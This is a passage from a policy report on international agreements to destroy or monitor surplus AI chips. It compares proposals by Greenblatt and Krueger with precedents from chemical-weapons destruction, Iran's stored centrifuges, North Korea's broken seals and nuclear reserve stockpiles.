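Equal percentages are the obvious starting point for a negotiation, although Greenblatt's proposal does not require both countries to destroy the same fraction of their chips. Equal cuts preserve the ratio between the two stocks and shrink the absolute gap. The figures below again use a world total of 34 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China.

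| Cut | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 million | 3.4 million | 21.1 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 12.2 million | 1.7 million | 10.5 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.4 million | 340,000 | 2.1 million | 7.2 to 1 |

The United States might object that it would destroy seven chips for every one that China destroyed. Cheating would also threaten the American lead more after a cut. If chip smuggling into China were at the top of Epoch AI's estimated range, China would have 940,000 more chips than under the median estimate. Those chips would hardly affect the American lead before any cut. But if China hid them and both countries cut their declared stocks by 90%, China would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents and the United States 2.4 million, less than twice as many.

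Beijing could object that the agreement made its second place permanent. The American lead in time would also grow, even though the gap in chips would shrink. If each country used all its chips for the illustrative training run, the United States would now finish in about one day and China in eight or nine. After a 90% cut, they would need about 12 days and 85 days, so the American lead would grow from about one week to more than ten weeks. China would also have to worry about American cheating, because a hidden 5% of today's American stock would be more than three times as large as everything China was allowed to keep.

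American companies could replace their losses sooner, too. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026. A cut that was equal at first would therefore become unequal unless the agreement also limited production. The United States would have to destroy 98.6% of its chips to get down to the 340,000 that China would have left after a 90% cut.

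The two sides would also dispute which unit to use for a quota. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Because they are slow at arithmetic, they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but they have so much memory bandwidth that, according to ChinaTalk, one H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If the quota were set in H100-equivalents, China could keep its H20s and destroy other chips, losing a smaller share of its inference capacity than of its H100-equivalents. If it were set by number of chips, both sides would have a reason to destroy their oldest and slowest ones.

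### Krueger's proposal to remove the supply chain

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, went further in April 2026 and proposed getting rid of all advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The weak point of destroying chips alone is that they can be replaced. If the factories were gone too, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. The places to start would be the same companies that make a production limit feasible, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Krueger adds the German firm Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's machines.

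Krueger envisages an international commitment with ways for countries to check each other's compliance, and thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring others in. Governments would buy out the companies that had to close. They would also buy back chips missing from the records, perhaps at well above the market price. Another programme would prevent anyone from rebuilding the industry, and might include surveillance of its former workers.

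The buybacks would address part of the counting problem, since a dealer or small company with smuggled chips would have a reason to come forward. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the offer would have to at least match that. The buybacks would not tempt a government that was hiding chips.

Krueger's main political argument comes from a fear that, if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build each year, governments will watch more and more of what people do with computers. A sudden disaster could instead lead them to bomb data centres, risking a world war. Removing the hardware early would avoid both outcomes, and Krueger thinks ordinary consumers would lose little besides AI itself, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

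Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments could monitor AI chips in data centres without also monitoring consumer devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop does not contain one, and wiring together hundreds of weaker chips works badly because of delays and memory limits.

That is a good answer for now, but it weakens if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling threefold each year, less than one H100 could do the work of those 16 after three years. After six years, it would take about a fiftieth of an H100, which a home graphics card could supply. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Destroying data-centre chips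 would not remove this problem, though it would probably slow improvements in algorithms by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments.

Krueger leaves the scope of the closures unclear. The factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones and other products. Closing them would cause losses well beyond AI, but if they stayed open, inspectors would have to make sure they never made AI chips again.

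Critics of dismantling also worry that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips would give a country a large advantage if almost no other chips existed, but little advantage if there were tens of millions. If talks on a safe way to restart AI development dragged on for years, a secret project might improve its algorithms enough to overtake everyone. Supporters reply that spies would probably discover such a project, and that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would be willing to bomb it. That threat would be more credible against a small country than against the United States or China.

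### If the agreement proves a mistake or collapses

Parties could not recover destroyed chips if they later found that they had set the limits too low or that the danger was smaller than they feared, or if they fell out and abandoned the agreement. Factories could make replacements, which is the usual reply to this objection, but the time needed depends on production. If factories had kept running at their forecast pace, worldwide output in early 2027 could replace in less than five months all the chips that the United States would lose in a 90% cut. China, relying on Huawei's output in late 2025, would need nearly six years, though Huawei's output is growing.

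Greenblatt's version is easy to undo because a party that regretted its cuts could replace its chips quickly. A violator could do the same, so this version gives limited protection unless the agreement also caps production. The protection from Krueger's version would last even if the agreement collapsed, because nobody could resume the race at its old speed, but a mistake would take many years to undo.

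The expected length of the agreement matters too. AI chips last only a few years, so most of those destroyed at the start of a halt lasting decades would have been worthless by its end. In a pause of one or two years, the owners would lose chips they could have used again afterward.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and decided against it. They accept that this would lengthen breakout time, but they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so they do not think the added delay is clearly worth losing the chips' benefits. Their objection depends on verification working, and it is weaker against destroying only a surplus, since the remaining chips could keep the most valuable services running.

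Parties that chose destruction could limit the damage from a mistake by destroying their chips in matched instalments. A first cut of 50% would leave each side with enough chips to respond if the other cheated, and a counting error of 5% would matter little at that stage. The parties could then compare sales records, customs data and inspection results before deciding whether they knew enough to destroy more.

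## Chemical weapons: what an obligation to destroy took in practice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It required members that owned such weapons to destroy them in stages, under inspection, within ten years. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, an American rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023, more than 16 years after that deadline.

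### What the treaty requires

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. States first had to declare what they owned. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the treaty's verification annex, requires the quantity of each chemical, the coordinates of each store, a site plan showing the bunkers, and an inventory by type and size of munition. States also had to list transfers of more than a tonne a year since 1946, which gave inspectors a second set of records to compare.

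Under OPCW's *Article IV*, nothing could leave a chemical weapons store except to go to a destruction plant. Inspectors counted the weapons, attached seals and tags where needed, and used monitoring instruments alongside visits. They chose sites unpredictably and gave 48 hours' notice. Owners could maintain their weapons but not replace the chemical or the shell around it, because that would have renewed an ageing stock. Inspections continued until the store was empty.

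Each state could choose its own method of destruction as long as the result was "essentially irreversible". The treaty rules out dumping weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. Inspectors had the right to watch the weapons arrive, follow the process, and check the end product and the mutilated metal parts. The owner paid for both the destruction and the inspections. A state could ask to convert the factories that had made the weapons to peaceful use instead of destroying them, as NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains.

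For the most dangerous category, which includes sarin and mustard agent, each state had to destroy 1% of its stock within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of it within ten. The parties could extend the final deadline to at most 15 years. Koplow (2012) recounts in *Train Wreck* that negotiators added the extension as a compromise because Russia had warned that the ten-year deadline would be hard to meet.

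### How far the deadlines slipped

SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011) reports that countries with declared chemical weapons had destroyed about a quarter of their stocks by the original deadline of April 2007. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had granted extensions in December 2006, and Russia and the United States received the longest ones allowed. The tonnages below come from *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

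| State | Declared stock (tons) | Deadline, with any extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | about 40,000 | April 2012 | 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Libya declared about 1,400 tons of chemical weapons, and Iraq declared an unspecified quantity sealed in two bombed bunkers. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023), so Russia and the United States had owned more than nine tenths of it.

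Countries with small stocks also had trouble destroying them. Albania missed its deadline with only 16 tons to destroy, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. In Libya, a heating unit failed in February 2011, and civil war and a UN embargo then kept the replacement part out of the country.

### Why it took so long

The United States had begun destroying its chemical weapons before the treaty required it to. Congress ordered the destruction of the stockpile in 1985, and the Army expected to finish within nine years. The work was harder than expected because the weapons combined explosives with poison, and many were corroded or leaking. Trials of chemical treatment proved slow and expensive, so the Army chose incineration and opened its first plant in 1990 on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific.

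People who lived near the other stores worried about what would come out of the incinerator chimneys. One of them was Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker who lived five miles from the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky. The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023) describes how Williams and other campaigners lobbied lawmakers and brought in their own experts. Activists blocked incinerators in four states. The National Academy of Sciences had judged incineration safe, but Congress told the Army to find another method for Blue Grass and the depot at Pueblo, Colorado.

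In 1994 Congress also banned moving the weapons between states, which ruled out the obvious way to save time. The Army had considered building only three incinerators on the mainland and taking all the weapons there. By 2010 the Defense Department had concluded that shipping the remaining weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017, but the law still forbade it.

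The replacement method was neutralisation, in which workers drain the weapon and mix the agent with hot water and caustic soda to break it down into a much less toxic liquid. At Pueblo, bacteria then digested the liquid, much as they do in a sewage works. The Defense Department chose neutralisation for Pueblo in 2002 and for Blue Grass in 2003, but according to PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026), destruction began at Pueblo in 2015 and the main operation at Blue Grass began in 2019. In between, contractors had to design, build and test plants that were the first of their kind. At Blue Grass, engineers abandoned the planned second stage of treatment, and trucks took the liquid to a plant in Texas for incineration.

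State regulators also controlled the pace. Pueblo's detonation chambers, which destroy munitions with heat, could each handle up to 12 mortar rounds an hour. Colorado at first allowed only three an hour, with one chamber running at a time, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, had already found that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method.

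The estimates below are Koplow's, except for the final bill, which is the Salt Lake Tribune's.

| Year of estimate | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | 1994 |
| 1990 | $3.4 billion | 1997 |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion | 2004 |
| 2001 | $24.0 billion | 2011 |
| 2012 | over $38 billion | 2023 |
| 2023 (final bill) | close to $42 billion | 2023 |

The cost grew about 25-fold, though inflation over nearly four decades accounts for some of that. The last tenth of the stockpile was by far the most expensive per ton. The Defense Department put the cost of Pueblo and Blue Grass at $14.3 billion for 3,136 tons of agent, or about $4.6 million a ton. Destroying some 28,000 tons at the other sites cost about $28 billion, or about $1 million a ton.

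Russia had a larger stock and much less money. The United States helped pay for the work, and in 2002 the leaders of the G8 countries promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider programme that included destroying chemical weapons. Even with this help, Russia had destroyed only 60% of its stock by the end of 2011, but it finished about six years before the United States.

### Why the other parties accepted the delay

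By 2011 it was clear that Russia, the United States and Libya would miss the April 2012 deadline, and the treaty allowed no further extension. It did allow sanctions, such as suspending a state's rights under the treaty, but the OPCW's Executive Council did not consider them workable. The parties instead used their general power to decide any matter within the treaty's scope.

The OPCW decision *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) required the three states to finish destroying their chemical weapons "in the shortest time possible". Each had to submit a detailed plan with its own completion date, report on progress at every regular session of the Council, and invite delegations to see the work. The head of the OPCW would report separately, using the inspectors' own figures. The United States eventually committed to a deadline of 30 September 2023 and finished 12 weeks early.

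The vote was 101 to 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Iran cast the only vote against. It had called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and wanted the parties to report the matter to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. In the decision, the parties instead attributed the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the three states.

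Iran's legal argument was stronger than the vote suggests. Koplow also considers the delay a "material breach" by both large powers, even without bad faith, and argues that the United States should have admitted this instead of relying on quiet diplomacy. But although both countries missed the deadline, there was little sign of breakout. Inspectors had counted the weapons and were still checking the stores. By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its stock, and the rest had little military use. The country had made almost no chemical weapons since 1969, and the Defense Department had called 90% of the stockpile obsolete in the early 1980s.

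The power of Russia and the United States probably mattered as well. Sergey Batsanov, a former Russian negotiator of the treaty, saw little desire among the parties to punish the two countries. Both were late in destroying their weapons, so neither was in a good position to accuse the other.

### What the declarations left out

The OPCW's announcement in 2023 covered only the stocks that states had declared, and Syria shows how much that limit can matter. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack in the Ghouta area of Damascus, and then destroyed its declared stock with foreign help. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports that OPCW investigators nevertheless found that Syria had used chemical weapons multiple times between 2013 and 2018. Some of the later attacks might have used newly made chemicals, but American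 officials said in July 2023 that Syria also had undeclared stocks.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*, the same officials accused Russia of keeping undeclared weapons and using them against the former spy Sergei Skripal and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Doubts about Russian figures predated the treaty. Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their stocks under a 1989 agreement, and American officials found the Soviet data inaccurate and incomplete.

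Governments themselves corrected some false declarations. Albania joined the treaty in 1994 but acknowledged its weapons only in 2003. Libya joined in 2004 under Muammar Gaddafi, and after his fall the new government declared materials at two previously undisclosed sites in November 2011. In both cases, inspectors had been working from a false declaration for years.

Poor records can leave a count of weapons incomplete even when nobody is cheating. According to Koplow, the US Army estimated in 1993 that chemical weapons or waste could be buried at up to 215 places across 33 states. The treaty lets countries leave alone anything they buried before 1977 that stays buried, so the count would have been incomplete even if every country had fully complied.

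### What carries over to chips

Toxicity caused most of the American delay, but it would not delay the destruction of chips. A chip shredder would not need a sealed plant run by robots, and people would have much less reason to object to one nearby. If a shredder took one chip every ten seconds, which would leave time to scan a serial number, ten shredders running day and night could destroy the reference stock of one million H100s in 12 days. Removing the chips from their servers and checking them against the declaration would probably take longer than shredding them.

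Domestic politics could still cause delays. American officials told the Senate in 1994 that they could meet the treaty's timetable, and the same year Congress banned moving the weapons between states. Governments owned the chemical weapons, but companies own most AI chips and could go to court or lobby for exemptions. A government would be wise to pass the laws it needs, including any on compensation, before the countdown to the first deadline begins.

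The deadlines would have to be much shorter, because under a ten-year schedule many chips would be obsolete before anyone had to shred them. Early instalments of destruction would also give little protection. In the earlier example without new production, a violator with a million stored chips would need 89 days to complete the illustrative training run, or about 113 days if it had already destroyed 45% of them.

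Even an agreement to destroy every surplus chip would therefore need inspected storage until the chips were destroyed. The convention's seals, tags and unpredictable visits could be adapted for this, but 48 hours' notice might be too long if workers could remove chips and leave convincing dummies. The wait would also be more dangerous than it was with chemical weapons, because a recently built AI chip could be put back into use immediately, while old mustard shells were of little use to the American army by 2012.

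For the same reason, parties to a chip agreement should expect to be less patient with missed deadlines than the OPCW's members were. Russia and the United States had a believable technical explanation for being late, but a government that was months late in shredding chips would have a much weaker one, so other governments could reasonably treat the delay as a warning. The parties would do better to agree in advance on the consequences of a missed deadline, such as extra inspections or other parties halting their own chip destruction, than to improvise as the OPCW's members did in 2011.

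As with chemical weapons, declared stocks of chips may not match actual stocks, but small omissions matter less with chips. A few grams of nerve agent can kill people, while 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 79 years for the illustrative training run. The convention requires a state that discovers weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy them under the same procedures. A similar rule for chips would give a new government, or a company that found smuggled processors in its data centre, a lawful way to correct the count.

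## Keeping chips switched off in monitored storage

Surplus chips could be kept in inspected storage permanently or only until they are destroyed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses inspected storage as a fallback when inspectors cannot be confident that running chips are doing only permitted work. The owner must then switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

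### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors at a storage site need to know that every declared chip is there, that it is a real chip and not a dummy, and that nobody is running it.

The count starts from a register of each country's chips. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of their chips, and would require an update at least every 90 days. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a rule that would allow data-centre AI chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors who found a stockpile anywhere else could then establish a violation without proving what the owner meant to do with it.

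Inspectors would also pick chips at random and run them on a test machine, because a serial number on a casing is weak evidence that the chip inside is real. A small sample can be enough to detect a large theft. To complete the illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, an owner would need to steal about 79,000 chips from the reference stock of one million H100s and replace them with dummies, which would make up 7.9% of the stock. If inspectors test n chips, the chance that they miss every dummy is 0.921ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 37. They would need about 3,000 tests to be equally sure of catching a theft of 1,000 chips, but so few chips would be of little use for large-scale training.

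After the tests, inspectors would close each container with a tamper-evident seal and point a camera at it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reports having more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. At 200 chips per container, the reference stock would need 5,000 seals.

Checking that the chips are off is even easier. At New Carlisle's power use per chip, 79,000 running H100s would draw about 125 megawatts, whereas a warehouse needs electricity only for things like lighting and climate control.

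Judging what a running chip computes is much harder than checking that a stored chip is switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the methods it reviews for checking AI development need years of research first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that nobody can verify rules about data-centre computation today, although five years of serious effort could change that. An owner can disguise a training run, and has commercial and military reasons to keep inspectors away from its code. A chip in storage runs no code, so the owner has no computation to disguise and fewer secrets to protect.

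The drawback is that inspection must continue without interruption for as long as the agreement lasts. Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken record of where each item has been "continuity of knowledge". If a camera fails for a week, or the owner turns them away, they have to count and test the stock again.

### In the racks or in a warehouse

The cheapest way to store the chips is to leave them where they are and cut the power. Nobody has to move delicate equipment, and inspectors already know the building. But the owner could restart the chips within days. If that took three days, the reference stock would finish the illustrative run in 32 days without any new chips. If workers first had to spend 60 days reinstalling the stock, it would take 89 days. Leaving chips in place also works badly in a building where other chips are still running, because secretly switching on 1% of the reference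 stock would add only 16 megawatts to the site's power consumption, which might look like ordinary variation.

Moving the chips to a warehouse makes their return slower and more visible, but how much depends on what is stored with them. The easiest option for an owner would be to store all 125,000 eight-chip servers complete, with their cables and network switches, but workers could then reinstall them fairly quickly. If the parties stored the chips in one place, the network equipment in another and the data centre's transformers in a third, a violator would have to collect all three, and any of the convoys could reveal the violation. If the owner had meanwhile filled the empty halls with other equipment, workers would have to remove that first.

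Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Moving chips without notice would therefore be a breach even before any were reinstalled. They also note that assets gathered in a few places are easier to watch and, in a crisis, easier to attack. Storage in a third country would put the chips beyond the owner's immediate reach, although the host government might seize them.

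### Why reversibility cuts both ways

The case for storage is that the parties may be wrong about the danger or about each other. If they later decide that the limits were unnecessary, or agree to end the agreement, the owners get working chips back. Governments may also be more willing to sign an agreement they can undo. Storage can also be an interim measure. Scher and colleagues expect that chips may have to stay off until monitoring technology matures, after which they could return to approved work.

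The main objection to storage is that a violator can reverse it too. A government that had stored its chips would only need to order its own workers to open the containers, whereas one that had destroyed them would have to find factories willing to supply replacements and spend about $31 billion, at the 2025 H100 price Scher and colleagues give. Storage therefore depends on every future government continuing to want the restraint. Supporters reply that the other parties could respond to a breach by switching their own stored chips back on, an argument also made for keeping nuclear warheads in reserve.

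The objection is strongest when chip production has stopped, because the stored chips are then the only quick source of large-scale computing power. Storage is most acceptable in agreements that let production continue, but those agreements have another weakness.

### How a sealed stock ages

A stored chip that has not deteriorated can perform as many operations after five years as when it was put away. Its military and commercial value still falls, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. A stockpile of old chips is also harder to use secretly, because it needs more power than modern chips with the same total capacity.

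How much this reduces the danger depends on how many new chips are made. If production matched forecasts, the reference stock's share of the world's computing capacity would fall from just under 2% at the end of 2026 to about 0.3% two years later. A government that broke the seals then would gain little relative to rivals that had kept buying new chips.

If the parties cap production, rivals have fewer new chips and the sealed stock keeps its relative importance for longer, but the parties can also use up the stock as replacements for old chips. Scher and colleagues would let a governing council limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. The parties could go further and require owners to take replacements from storage before buying new chips. If approved data centres held five million chips and 5% failed each year, they would need 250,000 replacements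 a year and empty the reference stock in four years.

Ageing offers much less protection against a single dangerous model. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, training that would have taken the reference stock 29 days would take it about three days after two years in storage, plus the time for reinstallation. The stock would be more dangerous in absolute terms, even though it would be less powerful relative to newer chips. Parties worried about this could agree to shred stored chips at a fixed age, say four years after manufacture, when the chips would be worth less to their owners.

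### Iran's stored centrifuges

The closest precedent is Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It limited Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Like AI chips, centrifuges are equally suited to permitted and forbidden work, and their owner can remove, store and reinstall them.

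*Annex I* of the JCPOA prescribed several treatments for surplus equipment. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had carried them out. In the table below, a cascade is a group of centrifuges linked by pipes.

| Equipment | What Iran did with it | Rough equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two cascades at Fordow | Left them in place, not spinning | Chips in their racks with the power off |
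| Surplus centrifuges at Natanz | Removed them and stored them under monitoring | Chips sealed in a warehouse |
| One cascade at the Natanz pilot plant | Took out the rotors and injected resin into the pipes | Servers without their chips, with ruined connectors |
| Core of the Arak reactor | Removed it and filled its openings with concrete | Shredded chips |

By far the largest number of machines went into storage. Iran cut the centrifuges installed at its main Natanz plant from over 16,000 to 5,060. The machines removed there included about 10,000 IR-1s, its oldest model, and about 1,000 more advanced IR-2ms, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Including those at Fordow, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

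Iran stored the surplus centrifuges on site, in Hall B of the Natanz enrichment plant, along with the pipework and electrical equipment they needed to run. Inspectors had the right to monitor them continuously for 15 years, five years longer than the cap of 5,060 was due to last. The agreement also let the stock of IR-1s shrink, because Iran had to replace broken machines from storage and could make new ones only when the reserve fell to 500.

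The Jordan Times' *Iran commits new breach of nuclear deal, expands enrichment* reports that the negotiators aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to a year. Storage accounted for only part of the gain, because Iran also gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, estimated the new breakout time at 7 to 13 months. The low figure assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2ms, so up to six months of warning depended on about 1,000 machines staying in Hall B. The institute also noted that the IAEA could not establish whether Iran had declared all its rotors and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge.

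The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a little over a year later. According to IAEA (2019), Iran told inspectors by letter on 8 September 2019 that it would reinstall piping for two cascades, one of 164 IR-4 centrifuges and one of 164 IR-2ms. FDD (2019), a Washington research institute that opposed the deal, reported that by mid-November Iran had taken both sets of machines out of storage, installed them and started enriching uranium. Iran's total enrichment capacity was by then 36% above the permitted level, partly because of other centrifuges.

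The return took less than ten weeks, close to the 60 days assumed for chips in the worked example. This is weak evidence of how long a large breach would take, because the 328 machines were only about 2.5% of those Iran had removed. Iran was also in no hurry, because it wanted the other governments to notice and offer sanctions relief.

The monitoring worked. Iran announced in advance that it would take centrifuges out of storage, and in March 2020 the IAEA could still report that all those remaining in storage had been under continuous monitoring, according to MEES, an energy newsletter. Other governments knew roughly which centrifuges Iran had put back into use and which it had not, but they could not make Iran stop.

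The stored IR-1s turned out to matter less than their number suggested. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that in August 2021 Iran was running about 6,000 of them and had thousands more in storage. But it was expanding its enrichment mainly by building better models. A country with a sealed stock of old chips would probably also prefer new ones if it could get them. When diplomats tried to revive the deal in 2022, the Institute for Science and International Security argued that Iran should destroy its advanced centrifuges this time. It estimated that storing them would leave a breakout time of only five to six months, instead of the 12 months the original deal had aimed for (quoted in Israel365 News, 2022). A chip agreement could similarly require owners to destroy their newest surplus chips and store the older ones, but they would then lose their most valuable hardware.

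### What became of the count by 2026

In June 2022 Iran took down cameras that the IAEA had installed under the deal. Three years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. Nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that broke out on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

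The 2025 strikes wrecked Iran's enrichment plants but left inspectors knowing less than before. The nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis said afterwards that the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had in storage, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 25*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that no one had verified how many centrifuges Iran had built before the war but never installed. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

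Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, is also unaccounted for. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV.

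Governments that stored chips would face the same risk. A party that suspected cheating might bomb a warehouse to stop the chips from leaving, and the owner would then have a strong reason to shut inspectors out. If some of the chips had already left, nobody outside the country would know how many.

### The concrete at Arak

The negotiators worried about the reactor Iran was building at Arak because its original design would have produced plutonium suitable for weapons. Under the deal, Iran removed the calandria, the vessel that holds the reactor's fuel channels, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA verified that nobody could use the vessel again. Foreign partners were to help Iran build a redesigned reactor that would produce much less plutonium.

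In January 2019 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on television that Iran had secretly bought replacements for the pipes it had to block. Radio Farda's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* (2019) quotes him as saying that the replacements would let Iran "quickly revert to the previous position". According to another Radio Farda report, only Salehi and the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had known about the purchase.

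Salehi may have exaggerated. He was answering hardliners who accused the government of pouring concrete into the heart of the reactor, so he had a reason to play down what Iran had given up. MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* records that he also dismissed pictures of the reactor pit full of cement as fakes. Pipes alone would not replace the calandria, and Iran had not brought the reactor into operation by the time Israel bombed it in June 2025. The concrete had lasted more than nine years, while the first centrifuges came out of storage in under four. But Iran had less reason to reverse the step at Arak, because it was getting a modern reactor in exchange.

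Spare parts would be a bigger problem with chips, because a new H100 can fully replace a shredded one, whereas Iran would still have needed a usable vessel for its pipes. A government could order extra chips before the talks finished, then destroy its declared stock on camera. Inspectors would therefore need purchase records that include undelivered orders.

### North Korea's broken seals

North Korea is a starker example of how storage can fail. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor and plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon and left about 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage there. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. IAEA inspectors lived near the site and monitored it with seals and cameras. In return, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors that were less suited to making bombs.

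The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium at places the seals did not cover, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. Within about ten days in December, North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

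The arrangement worked almost perfectly as an alarm, because the IAEA knew of the breach at once and told its member governments. But the rods were in North Korea, near the plant that could extract their plutonium. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the Council imposed no penalty. North Korea later said it had finished processing the rods by that summer, and it tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

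Under the 1994 agreement, the rods were eventually to be sent abroad, which would have made the seals unnecessary, but this never happened. After the seals were broken, other governments had about half a year before the plutonium was separated, and they spent it disagreeing about what to do. In the worked example with continuing production, a violator with a million stored chips would finish its training run in 79 days, so the other parties would have to agree on their response before anyone touched the containers.

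## Reserve stockpiles in nuclear disarmament, and whether reserves deter cheating

If one party broke the seals on its stored chips, the others could unseal their own. A government that expected this might leave its own seals intact. Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether the power to rearm deters cheating. The United States and Russia still keep thousands of warheads that they have taken off their missiles and bombers, a type of reserve known as a hedge stockpile.

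### Treaties that left the warheads intact

The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and the warheads loaded on them. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not warheads, which are small enough to fit in a truck, and neither government wanted foreign inspectors to learn its bomb designs. A warhead taken off a missile therefore no longer counted toward the limits, and its owner could keep it in storage. Even the 1987 treaty that required both countries to destroy all their medium-range missiles let them remove the nuclear warheads first.

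The Clinton administration made keeping a nuclear reserve official policy in its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of what American nuclear forces are for. Christopher Ford (2010) describes the policy as "lead and hedge" in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. The United States would lead in reducing deployed weapons but keep a significant number of warheads in reserve, along with missiles and bombers that could carry them, in case the world became more dangerous than expected.

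At a summit in Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin outlined a treaty, START III, that would have limited each country to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range weapons). It would also have included measures to disclose warhead stocks and destroy strategic warheads, so that neither country could quickly return to larger numbers. Formal negotiations were to begin once the previous treaty, START II, entered into force, but it never did.

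The Moscow Treaty of 2002 dropped the idea. It required the United States and Russia each to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but did not require them to destroy any. It had no inspection system of its own, and the limit expired on the day it took effect.

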